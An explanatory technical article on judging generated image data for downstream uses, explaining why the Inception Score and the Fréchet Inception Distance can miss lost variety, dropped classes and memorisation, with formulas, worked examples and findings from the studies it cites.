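# Judging generated data for downstream use: the limits of FID, Inception Score and related metrics

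## What generated data is used for and what must be judged

Generated data, often called synthetic data, is data that a model produces rather than data recorded from the world. The model, called a generator, learns from real examples, such as photographs or medical scans, and then produces new items that resemble them. Image generators fall into two main families. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

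People turn to generators mostly because real data is scarce, expensive or private. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a classifier to recognise injuries for a robotic triage system. Staging wounds on manikins gave them 8 to 16 usable photographs for about four hours of work. Every generator that they ran themselves made at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours of processor time. Whether generated images can replace real ones depends on what they will be used for, which practitioners call the downstream task.

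### Four uses and what each one needs

Suppose a hospital has 40 brain scans that show a rare tumour and several thousand that show none, and wants software that flags the tumour. Generated scans could help in four ways.

The hospital might use the generated scans to replace real data. Privacy rules may stop it from sharing its patients' scans, so it gives an outside team a synthetic set, and the team trains a classifier only on that. *SoK* (2025) surveys image generation for this purpose and measures the privacy risk with membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) studies the same arrangement for rare childhood diseases, using recognition models trained only on synthetic faces. A replacement set has to contain everything the classifier needs to learn. If one kind of tumour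 is missing, the classifier gets no training on that kind before it is used on patients. The set must also be free of near-copies of real scans, which would defeat the purpose of protecting privacy.

A second use is augmentation, in which the hospital keeps all its real scans and adds generated ones. Gaps in the generated set matter less here because the real scans already supply much of the range, but poor images can make a good training set worse. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested both uses on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a GAN that could be set to produce cleaner but less varied images. The cleaner images did far worse than the varied ones as a replacement for the real photographs but better as an addition to them, where some settings raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

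The hospital could also generate only tumour scans, to enlarge the rare class. *Data Safety* (2026) describes this as common practice when images of a disease are very scarce, alongside two other ways of combining the data: mixing generated images into every class, and training on generated images before fine-tuning on a few real ones. To fill a rare class, the generator must produce varied images of the class for which it has the fewest examples to learn from. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) predicts that generators will be least accurate where data is scarce, and found that models trained in the ordinary way on synthetic data did worse on most underrepresented groups than a model trained on the real data. If nearly all the tumour scans are generated and all the healthy ones are real, a classifier can do well in training by detecting traces of the generator instead of the tumour.

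Generated images can still be useful for training. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training*, generated varied examples of four rare gut conditions from a single reference image. A classifier trained with these images reached an average precision-recall score of 0.708 (1 is perfect), against 0.612 with the best rival method. They also showed the images to five novice endoscopists, whose recall for one easily missed tumour rose from 10% to 100%. The novices took the same test before and after, with no comparison group, so some of that gain may come from practice.

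The last use is testing. Forty tumours are too few to test a finished detector well, especially on a subgroup such as children. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) generated test sets for small subgroups and for changed conditions. These sets gave better estimates of a model's performance in those cases than the limited real test data did. A test set needs cases as hard as the real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that even their plausible-looking images were often simplified, textbook versions of an injury, easier to classify than real photographs. A detector tested on such images would seem more accurate than it is.

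Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) argue in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that a generative model should be evaluated directly on the application it is meant for, because good performance in one application is poor evidence of good performance in another. Compression, for instance, needs a model that allows for every plausible image, while repairing a damaged photograph may need only one plausible answer. Ravuri and Vinyals give a similar example from speech. A speech recogniser has to cope with every way of saying a sentence, including through a bad microphone, whereas a speech synthesiser only has to sound natural.

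### Fidelity, coverage and utility

Anyone judging a generated dataset needs to assess its fidelity, coverage and utility. Fidelity is how closely the generated data resembles real data, and it is called sample fidelity when it refers to single items. Coverage is how much of the real data's range the generated data reaches. Utility is how well the downstream task goes on real test data when the generated data is used for it, and assessing it means finding out whether the generated data improves the result.

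Generated images can look realistic yet miss much of the variation in real data. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) trained a diffusion model on brain MRI slices and found its output hard to tell from real slices by eye. But when they checked 500 real slices, 38% had at least one generated slice close by, with closeness measured by a network trained on radiology images. A second set of real slices, from other patients, scored 97% on the same measure. The 38% would change with a different network or cut-off for "close", but the gap between the two figures is large.

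Generated data can also have high fidelity but low utility. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) trained GANs on handwritten digits with two methods. Online workers could barely tell the first method's digits from real ones, and were right 52.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The second method's digits were visibly fake. Each GAN also helped to train a digit classifier from a small number of labelled examples, and the second method produced the better classifier. Zhang and colleagues got a comparable result with modern generators. They used seven methods to bring each class of injury photographs up to 2,000 images, and no generator consistently beat a standard technique that only distorts the real photographs.

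A generator that copies its training data can pass all three checks. Theis and colleagues point out that a lookup table of stored training images would produce convincing samples. A large enough table would also cover the range of the data, and Ravuri and Vinyals note that a classifier trained on a memorised copy of the training set would score the same as one trained on the original. Such a generator adds nothing, and if it was used to protect privacy, it has leaked the data. Nishankar and colleagues therefore measure memorisation separately from fidelity and coverage.

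### Support and how a generator loses it

If every real tumour scan were a black dot on a sheet of paper, with similar scans close together, the dots would form islands, one for each kind of tumour. Each island would have some breadth because tumours of the same kind differ in size and position, and scanners differ too. Together, the islands would represent the support of the real data, which is the range of cases the distribution can produce.

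We can now mark the generated scans as red dots. Support collapse is the loss of part of that range, and it takes two forms. In mode dropping, an island has no red dots because the generator never makes that kind of tumour. In the other form, every island has red dots, but they crowd into one small area of each island because the generator makes each kind of tumour in nearly the same way every time. In both cases all the red dots are on land, so a radiologist who looked at the scans one at a time would find nothing wrong with them.

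Salimans and colleagues explain why GANs tend to produce images that are too alike. The discriminator looks at each image separately, so its feedback doesn't push the generator to make its images differ from one another, and they all drift toward whatever the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. Other generators can have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on their few injury photographs, the images it generated were coherent but very much alike. Simulated images can also vary too little. In *Beyond Fidelity* (2026), Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration examined 1,000 head scans simulated from variations on a single digital model of a head. Plotted by image features, the simulated scans formed a tight cluster, while the real ones spread over a much larger area.

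A generator's support is the set of outputs it can produce, however rarely. If it produces one kind of tumour once in a million images, that kind is in its support, but a set of 5,000 images will almost certainly not include it. A sample of that size therefore can't reliably show whether the generator produces that kind of tumour rarely or never.

### How feature-based scores work

Looking at images one at a time cannot reveal a missing island, so researchers compare whole sets. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, since moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same and changes almost every number in it. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe the procedure that most scores share instead:

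1. Pass the real and the generated images through a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Each set becomes a cloud of points.
2. Summarise each cloud, for example by its average position and its spread.
3. Measure how far apart the two summaries are.

Kahaki and colleagues put 3,775 real American mammograms and 5,000 images from each of two synthetic sets through DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. They reduced the features to two dimensions, drew an outline around each cloud of points, and measured how much the real and synthetic outlines overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Images from a diffusion model trained on Swedish mammograms scored 0.76, and images from a GAN trained on Vietnamese ones scored 0.41. The two sets differ in both generator type and training population, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference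 in scores. The team is still studying how such measures relate to performance on real tasks.

Each step loses information. The network passes on only the features it has learned to detect, and the summary keeps only some of those. The final distance is measured against one particular reference set of real data, with whatever gaps that set has.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score (IS) in 2016 as an automatic substitute for human annotators, whose judgments varied with how the task was set up. The score is high when a classifier is confident about each generated image and its predictions are spread evenly across classes. In their test on small photographs, annotators could tell real images from generated ones 78.7% of the time. This fell to 71.4% when the generated images were limited to the top-scoring 1%.

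The IS doesn't compare generated images with real ones. To fix this, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The FID compares the means and covariances of real and generated features, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. They described the FID as consistent with human judgment, but their evidence was indirect. They damaged photographs of faces with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other disturbances, and found that the FID rose with the damage and tracked it more reliably than the IS did.

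Neither score measures fidelity and coverage separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that a single number cannot distinguish the different ways a generator fails. In a recent gut-lesion study by Yu and colleagues, for example, the method with the best FID (253, against 280 for their own method) made much less varied images, and specialists who did not know which method had made each image rated that method lower.

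The scores became standard anyway, largely because they take little computing and need no human raters. Ravuri and Vinyals estimated in 2019 that the alternative, training a new ImageNet classifier on the generated images, took about ten hours and cost about $15 in cloud computing. That is modest for a final check, but a FID calculation takes far less, so developers can repeat it throughout training. According to Nishankar and colleagues, the FID is still the most frequently reported metric in medical image synthesis, although the network behind it was trained on everyday photographs.

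## The Inception Score and what it misses when variety is lost

The Inception Score (IS) rewards an even spread of predicted classes, so many researchers take a high score as a sign of variety, and some still report it as a measure of coverage. Whether either use is justified depends on the formula's inputs.

### The formula

Salimans and colleagues pass each generated image x through the Inception network, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network returns a list of probabilities, p(y|x), one for each class y. The average of these lists over all the generated images is p(y), the overall mix of predicted classes. The score is:

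IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. For a single image it is:

KL = Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) − Σ p(y|x) ln p(y)

Both sums run over the classes. Averaging them over all the images, one sum at a time, gives a simpler expression.

1. The first sum is the negative of the entropy of p(y|x). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: it is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K classes share the probability equally. The average of the first sum is therefore −H(y|x), where H(y|x) is the average entropy of the predictions for single images.
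2. In the second sum, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so only p(y|x) changes from one image to the next, and its average is p(y). The average of the second sum is Σ p(y) ln p(y), or −H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the overall mix.

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

The score is at most K, the number of classes, because H(y) can't exceed ln K and H(y|x) can't be negative. It is at least 1 because the entropy of an average of distributions is never less than the average of their entropies, so H(y) is at least H(y|x). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000.

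### No real data enters the score

The Inception Score (IS) is calculated from only the generated images and the classifier, without a reference set, so it can't show whether the images resemble the data they are meant to imitate. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They treated the first five classes as the target and scored sets of real photographs that contained one class, then two, and so on up to ten. The FID, which uses a reference set, was best at five classes, but the IS kept rising as they added classes that the target did not contain.

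The IS also fails to detect when a generator copies its training images. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, built image sets with a growing share of training images. Every metric they tested detected the copying except the IS and the related Mode Score.

*Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced the Mode Score to account for the class mix of the real data. The original formula compares each prediction with the real class mix, then subtracts a comparison between the generated mix and the real one. But Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017) proved in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative* that the real mix appears in both parts and cancels out, so the Mode Score equals the Inception Score.

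The Inception Score ignores the class proportions of the real data, which matters when those classes are uneven. Suppose a hospital has 40 scans with a rare tumour and 4,000 without, and a two-class classifier labels them all with certainty. The real scans score about 1.06, while a generated set with equal numbers of both would score 2. The hospital may want a balanced set for training, but the score doesn't show that the proportions have changed.

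### A ten-class example

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes. A classifier gives each real image a probability of 0.9 for its correct class and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other nine. The table compares the real images with four generated sets.

| Set of images | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, 0.9 confidence | 2.30 | 0.54 | 5.8 |
| One perfect image per class, repeated | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |
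| Six classes only, full confidence | 1.79 | 0 | 6 |
| Six classes only, 0.9 confidence | 1.96 | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| One perfect image, repeated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With ten classes, a generator that makes only one perfect image per class gets the highest possible Inception Score. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) describes this extreme case. A classifier trained on those ten images would learn almost nothing about how images vary within a class.

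The generator that drops four classes also outscores the real images, 6 to 5.8, because the classifier is certain about its images of the other six. If the classifier were only as confident about them as about the real images, the generator would score 4.1, and the loss would be obvious. Ravuri and Vinyals later found a similar reversal on ImageNet, where a generator's images outscored real photographs but made far worse training data.

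The IS can reveal the loss of many classes if the classifier's confidence stays about the same, but it can't reveal a loss of variety within a class if the classifier's predictions don't change. Sajjadi and colleagues had two GANs that both ended up producing only the handwritten digit 1. One made only upright 1s and the other also made tilted ones, but a digit classifier gave the same predictions for both.

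A generator whose images are practically all the same has an IS of 1, the minimum, even if the classifier is sure of their class, because every p(y|x) equals p(y) and the divergence is zero (see the last row of the table). *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) makes a common mistake in saying that such a generator can have a very high IS. Salimans and colleagues likewise found that all their models with even partial collapse scored relatively low.

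### How far the score responds to dropped classes

Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, defended the IS as a measure of diversity. They simulated a set of classes, each represented by one point that the classifier labels with complete certainty. They removed classes at random 1,000 times and recalculated the average divergence, once with equally common classes and once with class frequencies that followed a bell curve. In both cases, the divergence generally rose with the number of remaining classes.

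When the remaining classes are equally common and the classifier is completely certain, this result follows directly from the formula, because the score equals the number of classes left. The simulation confirms that the IS falls when classes disappear and nothing else changes. Real generators usually also differ in how confidently the classifier labels their images, and the ten-class example shows that this can hide the loss. The simulation has only one point per class, so it cannot test the loss of variety within a class. The same paper acknowledges that if each class had several variants and the generator made only one variant of each, a classifier trained on those classes would not detect the loss.

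A GAN can get a higher Inception Score (IS) while producing repetitive images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a GAN variant scored 7.41, compared with 7.04 for a plain GAN. But when the researchers compared pairs of images within each class, the variant's most repetitive class had an average similarity of 0.61, while the other variants they measured stayed between 0.32 and 0.39.

Sajjadi and colleagues provide better support for the defence. They compared many generators of handwritten digits and found that the spread of predicted classes correlated at 0.89 with their measure of recall, which is how much of the real data a generator reproduces. Losing whole digits was evidently a large part of what went wrong with those generators. Their classifier was trained on the same ten digits, so a missing digit showed up directly in its predictions.

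The Inception Score (IS) responds much less to lost variety when the classifier's labels don't fit the data. Xu and colleagues sorted photographs of faces and bedrooms into 50 clusters, then gradually removed clusters and replaced their images with others from the remaining clusters. The IS hardly changed even when almost all the clusters were gone, while the other metrics, apart from the Mode Score, responded clearly. Xu and colleagues suggest the IS changed so little because the classifier's ImageNet classes don't divide up faces or bedrooms in a useful way.

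The IS did better in another of their tests, where all the metrics responded when they replaced the images in a cluster with copies of the cluster's centre. The IS probably responded because the classifier had given the original images a variety of poorly fitting labels, and the copies reduced that variety. Since the IS depends only on the classifier's probabilities, it can react to a loss of variety within a real class only if the loss changes those probabilities.

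A classifier trained on the dataset's own classes makes meaningful predictions, but it learns to ignore differences within a class. One trained on ImageNet may pick up some of those differences, but we can't know in advance which ones.

### Barratt and Sharma's objections

By 2018 the IS was the most widely used metric for image generators. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) argued that it was a poor way to compare generators, and their results explain much of the later caution about it.

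A simple example uses single numbers instead of images. The numbers come from two equally common classes, whose bell curves are centred at −1 and 1 and overlap heavily. A number near zero could belong to either class, so even the best possible classifier cannot label it with confidence. A generator that produces only plus and minus infinity, half of each, scores 2, the maximum for two classes, because every number it produces can be classified with certainty. Numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the true distribution. The Inception Score favours examples that are easy to classify, and many real examples are not.

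Barratt and Sharma then showed that images can be altered to raise the score without looking any more natural. They started with the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and changed the pixels in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's probability for an assigned class, cycling through all 1,000 classes. The altered images scored 900.15 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10. Starting from random noise, the same method reached 986.10. Salimans and colleagues had warned in 2016 that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, and that the score should be used only as a "rough guide". Barratt and Sharma pointed out that developers who use the score to choose a model or to decide when to stop training are also optimising it, though more slowly.

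The score also depends on details unrelated to the generator. Two versions of Inception-v3, with ImageNet accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%, gave the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.74 and 10.85. The difference of 1.1 is more than three times the gap between the GANs that Zhou, Cai and colleagues ranked first and third on CIFAR-10, which scored 8.91 and 8.59. The usual practice of splitting the images into batches and averaging the scores also changes the result. One set of 50,000 images scored 9.91 as a whole and about 0.1 less after splitting, probably because a small batch gives a poor estimate of the mix across 1,000 classes.

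Barratt and Sharma also objected to using the score on anything but ImageNet. They measured the average entropy of the classifier's predictions in bits, on a scale from 0 to about 10. It was 1.97 for real ImageNet photographs, 4.664 for real CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.512 for random noise. By this measure, CIFAR-10 is closer to noise than to ImageNet, which the classifier was trained on. The classifier's ten most common predictions for CIFAR-10 included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class. Zhou, Cai and colleagues found that its predictions were also much less certain for some real CIFAR-10 classes than for others, with an entropy for birds nearly 1.8 times that for trucks. A generator could therefore improve the part of its score that rewards confident predictions by making clearer trucks and neglecting birds.

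### The score as a measure of coverage in 2026

Researchers still use the IS to measure variety. *SwiftExplorer* (2026), a paper on image diffusion models, lists it under "Generative Diversity". Kahaki, Li and colleagues list it under coverage in *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (2026), following the evaluation framework in *Scorecards for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (2024). The framework's example of coverage compares the spread of synthetic data with that of patient data, which the IS does not do.

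The study trained diffusion models on four collections of stained tissue images. Each model had a coarse version, whose images had an unnatural colour cast, and a fine-tuned version with more realistic colour and texture. Since ImageNet's classes mean little for tissue, the team replaced the class probabilities in the formula with the network's normalised features. They did this with both Inception-v3 and three networks trained on pathology images. In this version, y stands for a position in a list of features instead of a class, so a high score can't mean that the generated images cover many classes. *iADD* (October 2026) does much the same with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and still interprets the result as quality and diversity.

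With Inception-v3 features, the tissue images had IS values between 1.00 and 1.07, close to the minimum. In all four collections, the coarse and fine-tuned versions had the same score to two decimal places. On one collection, recall calculated with the same network rose from 0.0625 to 0.6875 after fine-tuning, while the IS stayed at 1.00. The test set had only about a dozen images, so the recall figures are rough, but they suggest that coverage changed greatly without affecting the IS.

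The pathology networks gave scores between 1.17 and 1.65. The team also trained a model to outline cell nuclei and compared its accuracy with each metric. The correlation was 0.61 for the pathology-based IS and 0.07 for the Inception-based one. The team suggests that more variety in the training images helps more than greater realism. The evidence for this is thin, because 0.61 is the strongest of the 14 correlations they calculated, and its p-value corresponds to about 16 data points, all from four collections that differ in many other ways. If variety explained the correlation, accuracy should also correlate with recall and the coverage metric (explained in a later section), which compare generated images with real ones. Those correlations were 0.05 and −0.06. The pathology-based IS may still be useful for predicting accuracy on this task, but the correlation would need another explanation.

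Real data allows a more direct test, because the researcher knows exactly what is missing. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) used 86,460 Spanish chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, which is the main source of variety in such images according to a radiology resident they consulted. When they kept only the X-rays from one scanner, the IS rose from 2.30 to 2.62. But when they trained a classifier on that half to detect pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.796 to 0.652. The smaller number of images doesn't seem to explain the drop, because a classifier trained on about the same number of X-rays, all from male patients, reached 0.813.

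A more informative report gives the IS alongside a comparison with real data for each class. In an appendix, *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an IS of 6.24 for generated animal faces in three classes. A three-class classifier could not produce a score above 3, so the score must come from a classifier with more classes than the dataset. The appendix also compares feature variance within each class, and the generated images had 75%, 85% and 92% of the variance of the real ones.

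## What the Fréchet Inception Distance can and cannot show

Unlike the Inception Score (IS), the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, using the features behind the classifier's predictions. But it reduces each set of images to an average and a measure of spread of those features, so two very different sets can have an FID of zero.

### The formula

Heusel and colleagues gave the formula as:

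FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

Here m and C describe the real images, and m′ and C′ the generated ones. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Pass every image in the reference set through Inception-v3 and record the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer, just before the network assigns class probabilities. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference.
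2. Average these lists to get m, the mean of each feature. Then calculate C, the covariance matrix, a table with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other cells record how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together.
3. Do the same for the generated images to get m′ and C′. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for this.
4. Take the difference between the two means for each feature, square it, and add up the results. This is the mean term.
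5. Work out the covariance term. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and (CC′)^½ is the matrix that gives CC′ when multiplied by itself. If the features were uncorrelated, this term would be the squared difference between the two standard deviations, added up over all the features.
6. Add the two terms.

Software can get the matrix square root wrong. Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that the usual routine returns spurious imaginary numbers when a set has too few items for its number of features. One implementation, for protein structures described by 32 features, failed on 32 structures but worked on 40.

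Heusel and colleagues kept only means and covariances for practical reasons. Two distributions are the same only if they agree on a very large family of averages, and means and covariances are the simplest of these. The researchers then assumed that the features follow a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so this choice adds the least information beyond those two measurements.

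### A lower bound on the true distance

The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance over all ways of moving points to turn the real distribution into the generated one. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

With a single feature, the algebra is short. Pair every real value x with a generated value y. The average of (x − y)² is:

(m − m′)² + s² + s′² − 2rss′

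Here s and s′ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and r is the correlation between the paired values. The choice of pairing affects only r, so the cheapest pairing is the one with the highest correlation. Since r can't exceed 1, no pairing can cost less than:

(m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

This is the FID formula for one feature. A pairing reaches r = 1 only if the two distributions have the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Any two normal distributions meet this condition, so the formula gives the exact distance between them. When the shapes differ, the true distance is higher.

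In a history of the distances named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, Wu traces this argument to a 1957 paper by Fréchet. Dowson and Landau extended the formula to Gaussians in many dimensions in 1982, and in 1990 Gelbrich proved that it gives a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the given means and covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, accordingly treat the FID of non-Gaussian data as the distance between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the data.

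An FID larger than the bias from using a limited number of images proves that the real and generated images differ in feature space. They may also differ when the FID is small, because the true distance between them in that space can be much larger than the FID. Even a true distance of zero would not show whether the generator had copied its training images.

### Worked examples with one feature

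The table compares the formula with the true squared distance in five cases. "Spread" means the standard deviation within a group.

| Real data | Generated data | Formula | True squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1/8 at −2, 3/4 at 0, 1/8 at +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | All at +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two equal classes centred on −5 and +5, spread 1 | The same two centres, no spread | 0.01 | 1 |
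| 99% centred on 0 and 1% on 5, spread 1 | Only the group centred on 0 | 0.016 | about 0.06 |
| 99% centred on 0 and 1% on 5, spread 1 | The same data shifted by 0.127 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

In the first row, the generator never produces a value that occurs in the real data, but the formula gives zero because both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If −1 and +1 represented two kinds of tumour, most of the generated scans would show something halfway between them.

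In the second row, the generator has dropped one of two equally common kinds. The mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0, so the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2. The formula works well here because the missing kind made up half the data and dropping it changed both the mean and the spread.

The third row is the one-image-per-class generator that could get a perfect IS. The gap between the classes accounts for nearly all of the overall spread, so removing the variety within each class lowers the spread only from 5.10 to 5. The formula therefore gives about 0.01, a hundredth of the true squared distance.

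The fourth row resembles the hospital with a rare tumour. The real data has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.117. Without the rare group these become 0 and 1, and the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.0137, about 0.016. Shifting the entire dataset by 0.127 (about 0.11 standard deviations), as a slightly different scanner setting might, gives the same score, although losing the tumour would ruin the dataset and the shift might not matter. The score is also roughly proportional to the square of the missing group's size, so losing a group half as common, at 0.5% of the data, would add only about 0.004.

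The worse dataset can even get the better, lower FID. Suppose the hospital wants as many tumour scans as healthy ones, and a generator reproduces both groups perfectly in equal numbers. Compared with the real 99-to-1 mixture, this set has an FID of about 8.5, over 500 times the score of the set with no tumours. The real mixture is the wrong reference here because the hospital doesn't want its proportions. Comparing generated tumour scans with real tumour scans fixes this.

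Reporting the mean and covariance terms separately would help a little. The last two rows have equal totals, but the total for the shift comes entirely from the mean term, while the total for the lost group comes mostly from the covariance term.

### Labels and variety within classes

The FID is calculated without labels, so randomly shuffling the labels of a generated set would leave it unchanged, even though a classifier trained on that set would learn nothing useful. The FID can also miss the fault when a generator produces a healthy scan after being asked for a tumour. Calculating it separately for each class would catch both faults, but a full-rank covariance matrix for 2,048 features requires more than 2,048 images, and the rare classes that most need checking seldom have that many.

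Winter and Weinshall (2020), in *Multiclass non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Application to Classification from Very Small Sample*, tested whether the FID responds to lost variety within classes. Their generator makes each image from a list of numbers called a latent code. The codes for one class form a cluster, and codes close together give similar images. They used the generator to make two imitations of CIFAR-10. For the "concentrated" set they drew codes from near the centre of each cluster, so the images within a class looked alike. For the "sparse" set they drew codes from the whole cluster, so the images varied much more.

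They then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs. The classifier trained on the concentrated set had low accuracy, while the sparse set was effective training data. The two sets had nearly the same FID, so choosing by FID would hardly have favored the better one.

Winter and Weinshall blame the single Gaussian, which cannot represent ten separate classes. The third row of the table shows how that can happen, but it may not be the whole explanation. Ten class centres can differ along at most nine independent directions, and the features have 2,048. In the remaining directions, a loss of variety within classes should reduce the overall spread and raise the FID. The sparse images may also have been less realistic individually, since their codes lay further from the cluster centres, and this would have raised the FID of the set that was better for training. The experiment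 shows that two sets with similar scores can differ greatly as training data, but it doesn't separate these two causes.

### The dispute over the Gaussian assumption

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) made the best-known criticism of the assumption that features are Gaussian. They compared a round two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that were at first all identical to it. They then moved the four apart in different directions and shrank each one to keep the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance was zero at all seven stages, even when the mixture had become four separate clusters. Over the same stages, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of points within each set with the average similarity between the sets and makes no assumption about shape, rose from 0 to 244.9.

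They argued that real features look more like separate clusters than a single Gaussian, because Inception-v3 learned to separate 1,000 classes and its features should form at least that many clusters. They ran three standard statistical tests on the features of 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and all three rejected a Gaussian with p-values of practically zero. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) had already reported that Inception features are not Gaussian, and proposed fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each set and comparing the mixtures. Nishankar and colleagues give a simpler reason, which is that the network sets negative values to zero in its internal layers, while a Gaussian has no lower limit.

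In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply that non-Gaussian features don't by themselves undermine the FID, because its formula is also exact for other elliptically contoured distributions. The density of such a distribution depends only on an elliptical distance from the centre, as in a solid ellipsoid of evenly spread points.

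The reply is correct but limited. Wu explains that the formula is exact only if both distributions have the same profile, meaning that their density falls away from the centre in the same way. Elliptically contoured distributions are also symmetric about their centre. Wu and colleagues compared four networks on retinal images and found that Inception-v3 had the most feature values near zero. A feature that is close to zero for most images and large for a few has a skewed distribution, and thousands of such features are unlikely to have a symmetric joint distribution.

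With 30,000 images, even a slight departure from a Gaussian can produce a p-value near zero, so the statistical tests show that the Gaussian assumption is false but not how much it distorts the score. Jayasumana and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP features fail the same tests, so switching to CLIP would not make the assumption true.

Their comparison with human judgment suggests that something else was at fault, at least in that case. They showed raters pairs of images, one from a text-to-image model called Muse and one from the same model stopped early, which made its images worse. Raters preferred the full model's image 92.5% of the time, but the early-stopped version had the better (lower) FID, 18.42 against 21.40. It also had the better Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies MMD to the same Inception features. Since the KID doesn't assume a Gaussian, the error probably came from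 something the two scores share, such as the Inception network.

The dispute over whether the features are Gaussian matters much less for large FIDs than for small ones, because the FID is a lower bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions, whatever their shape. Chen and colleagues go too far when they call the measurement ill-posed unless the features are close to Gaussian. Without that condition, the FID still measures the difference in means and covariances, but a low score does not show that the distributions match closely.

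### Which features the distance comes from

A single FID score doesn't show which features differ. In an October 2026 paper, Lee and Kim split the score into parts that can be examined one at a time.

Their method starts from the map that turns the Gaussian fitted to the real features into the one fitted to the generated features with the smallest average squared displacement. With one feature, the map shifts and stretches each value x to m′ + (s′/s)(x − m), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the real feature and m′ and s′ are those of the generated feature. With 2,048 features, a matrix does the stretching. The map gives every point a displacement, and the FID is the average squared length of these displacements.

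Lee and Kim define a direction's share of the FID as the average squared component of the displacement along that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the shares over any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole score. They then find the direction with the largest share, the one with the next largest share among those perpendicular to it, and so on. Each share has a mean part and a covariance part.

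They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, with one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions. The FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of it, and the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. If the distance had been spread evenly, each direction would have accounted for about 0.05%.

To find out what these directions meant, they wrote 24 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each pair, they used CLIP to select the 10% of real images closest to each description, then subtracted one group's average Inception features from the other's. They then expressed the main directions as combinations of these differences. The largest direction corresponded mostly to how simple the composition was, and the generated images were shifted 0.69 standard deviations towards single subjects.

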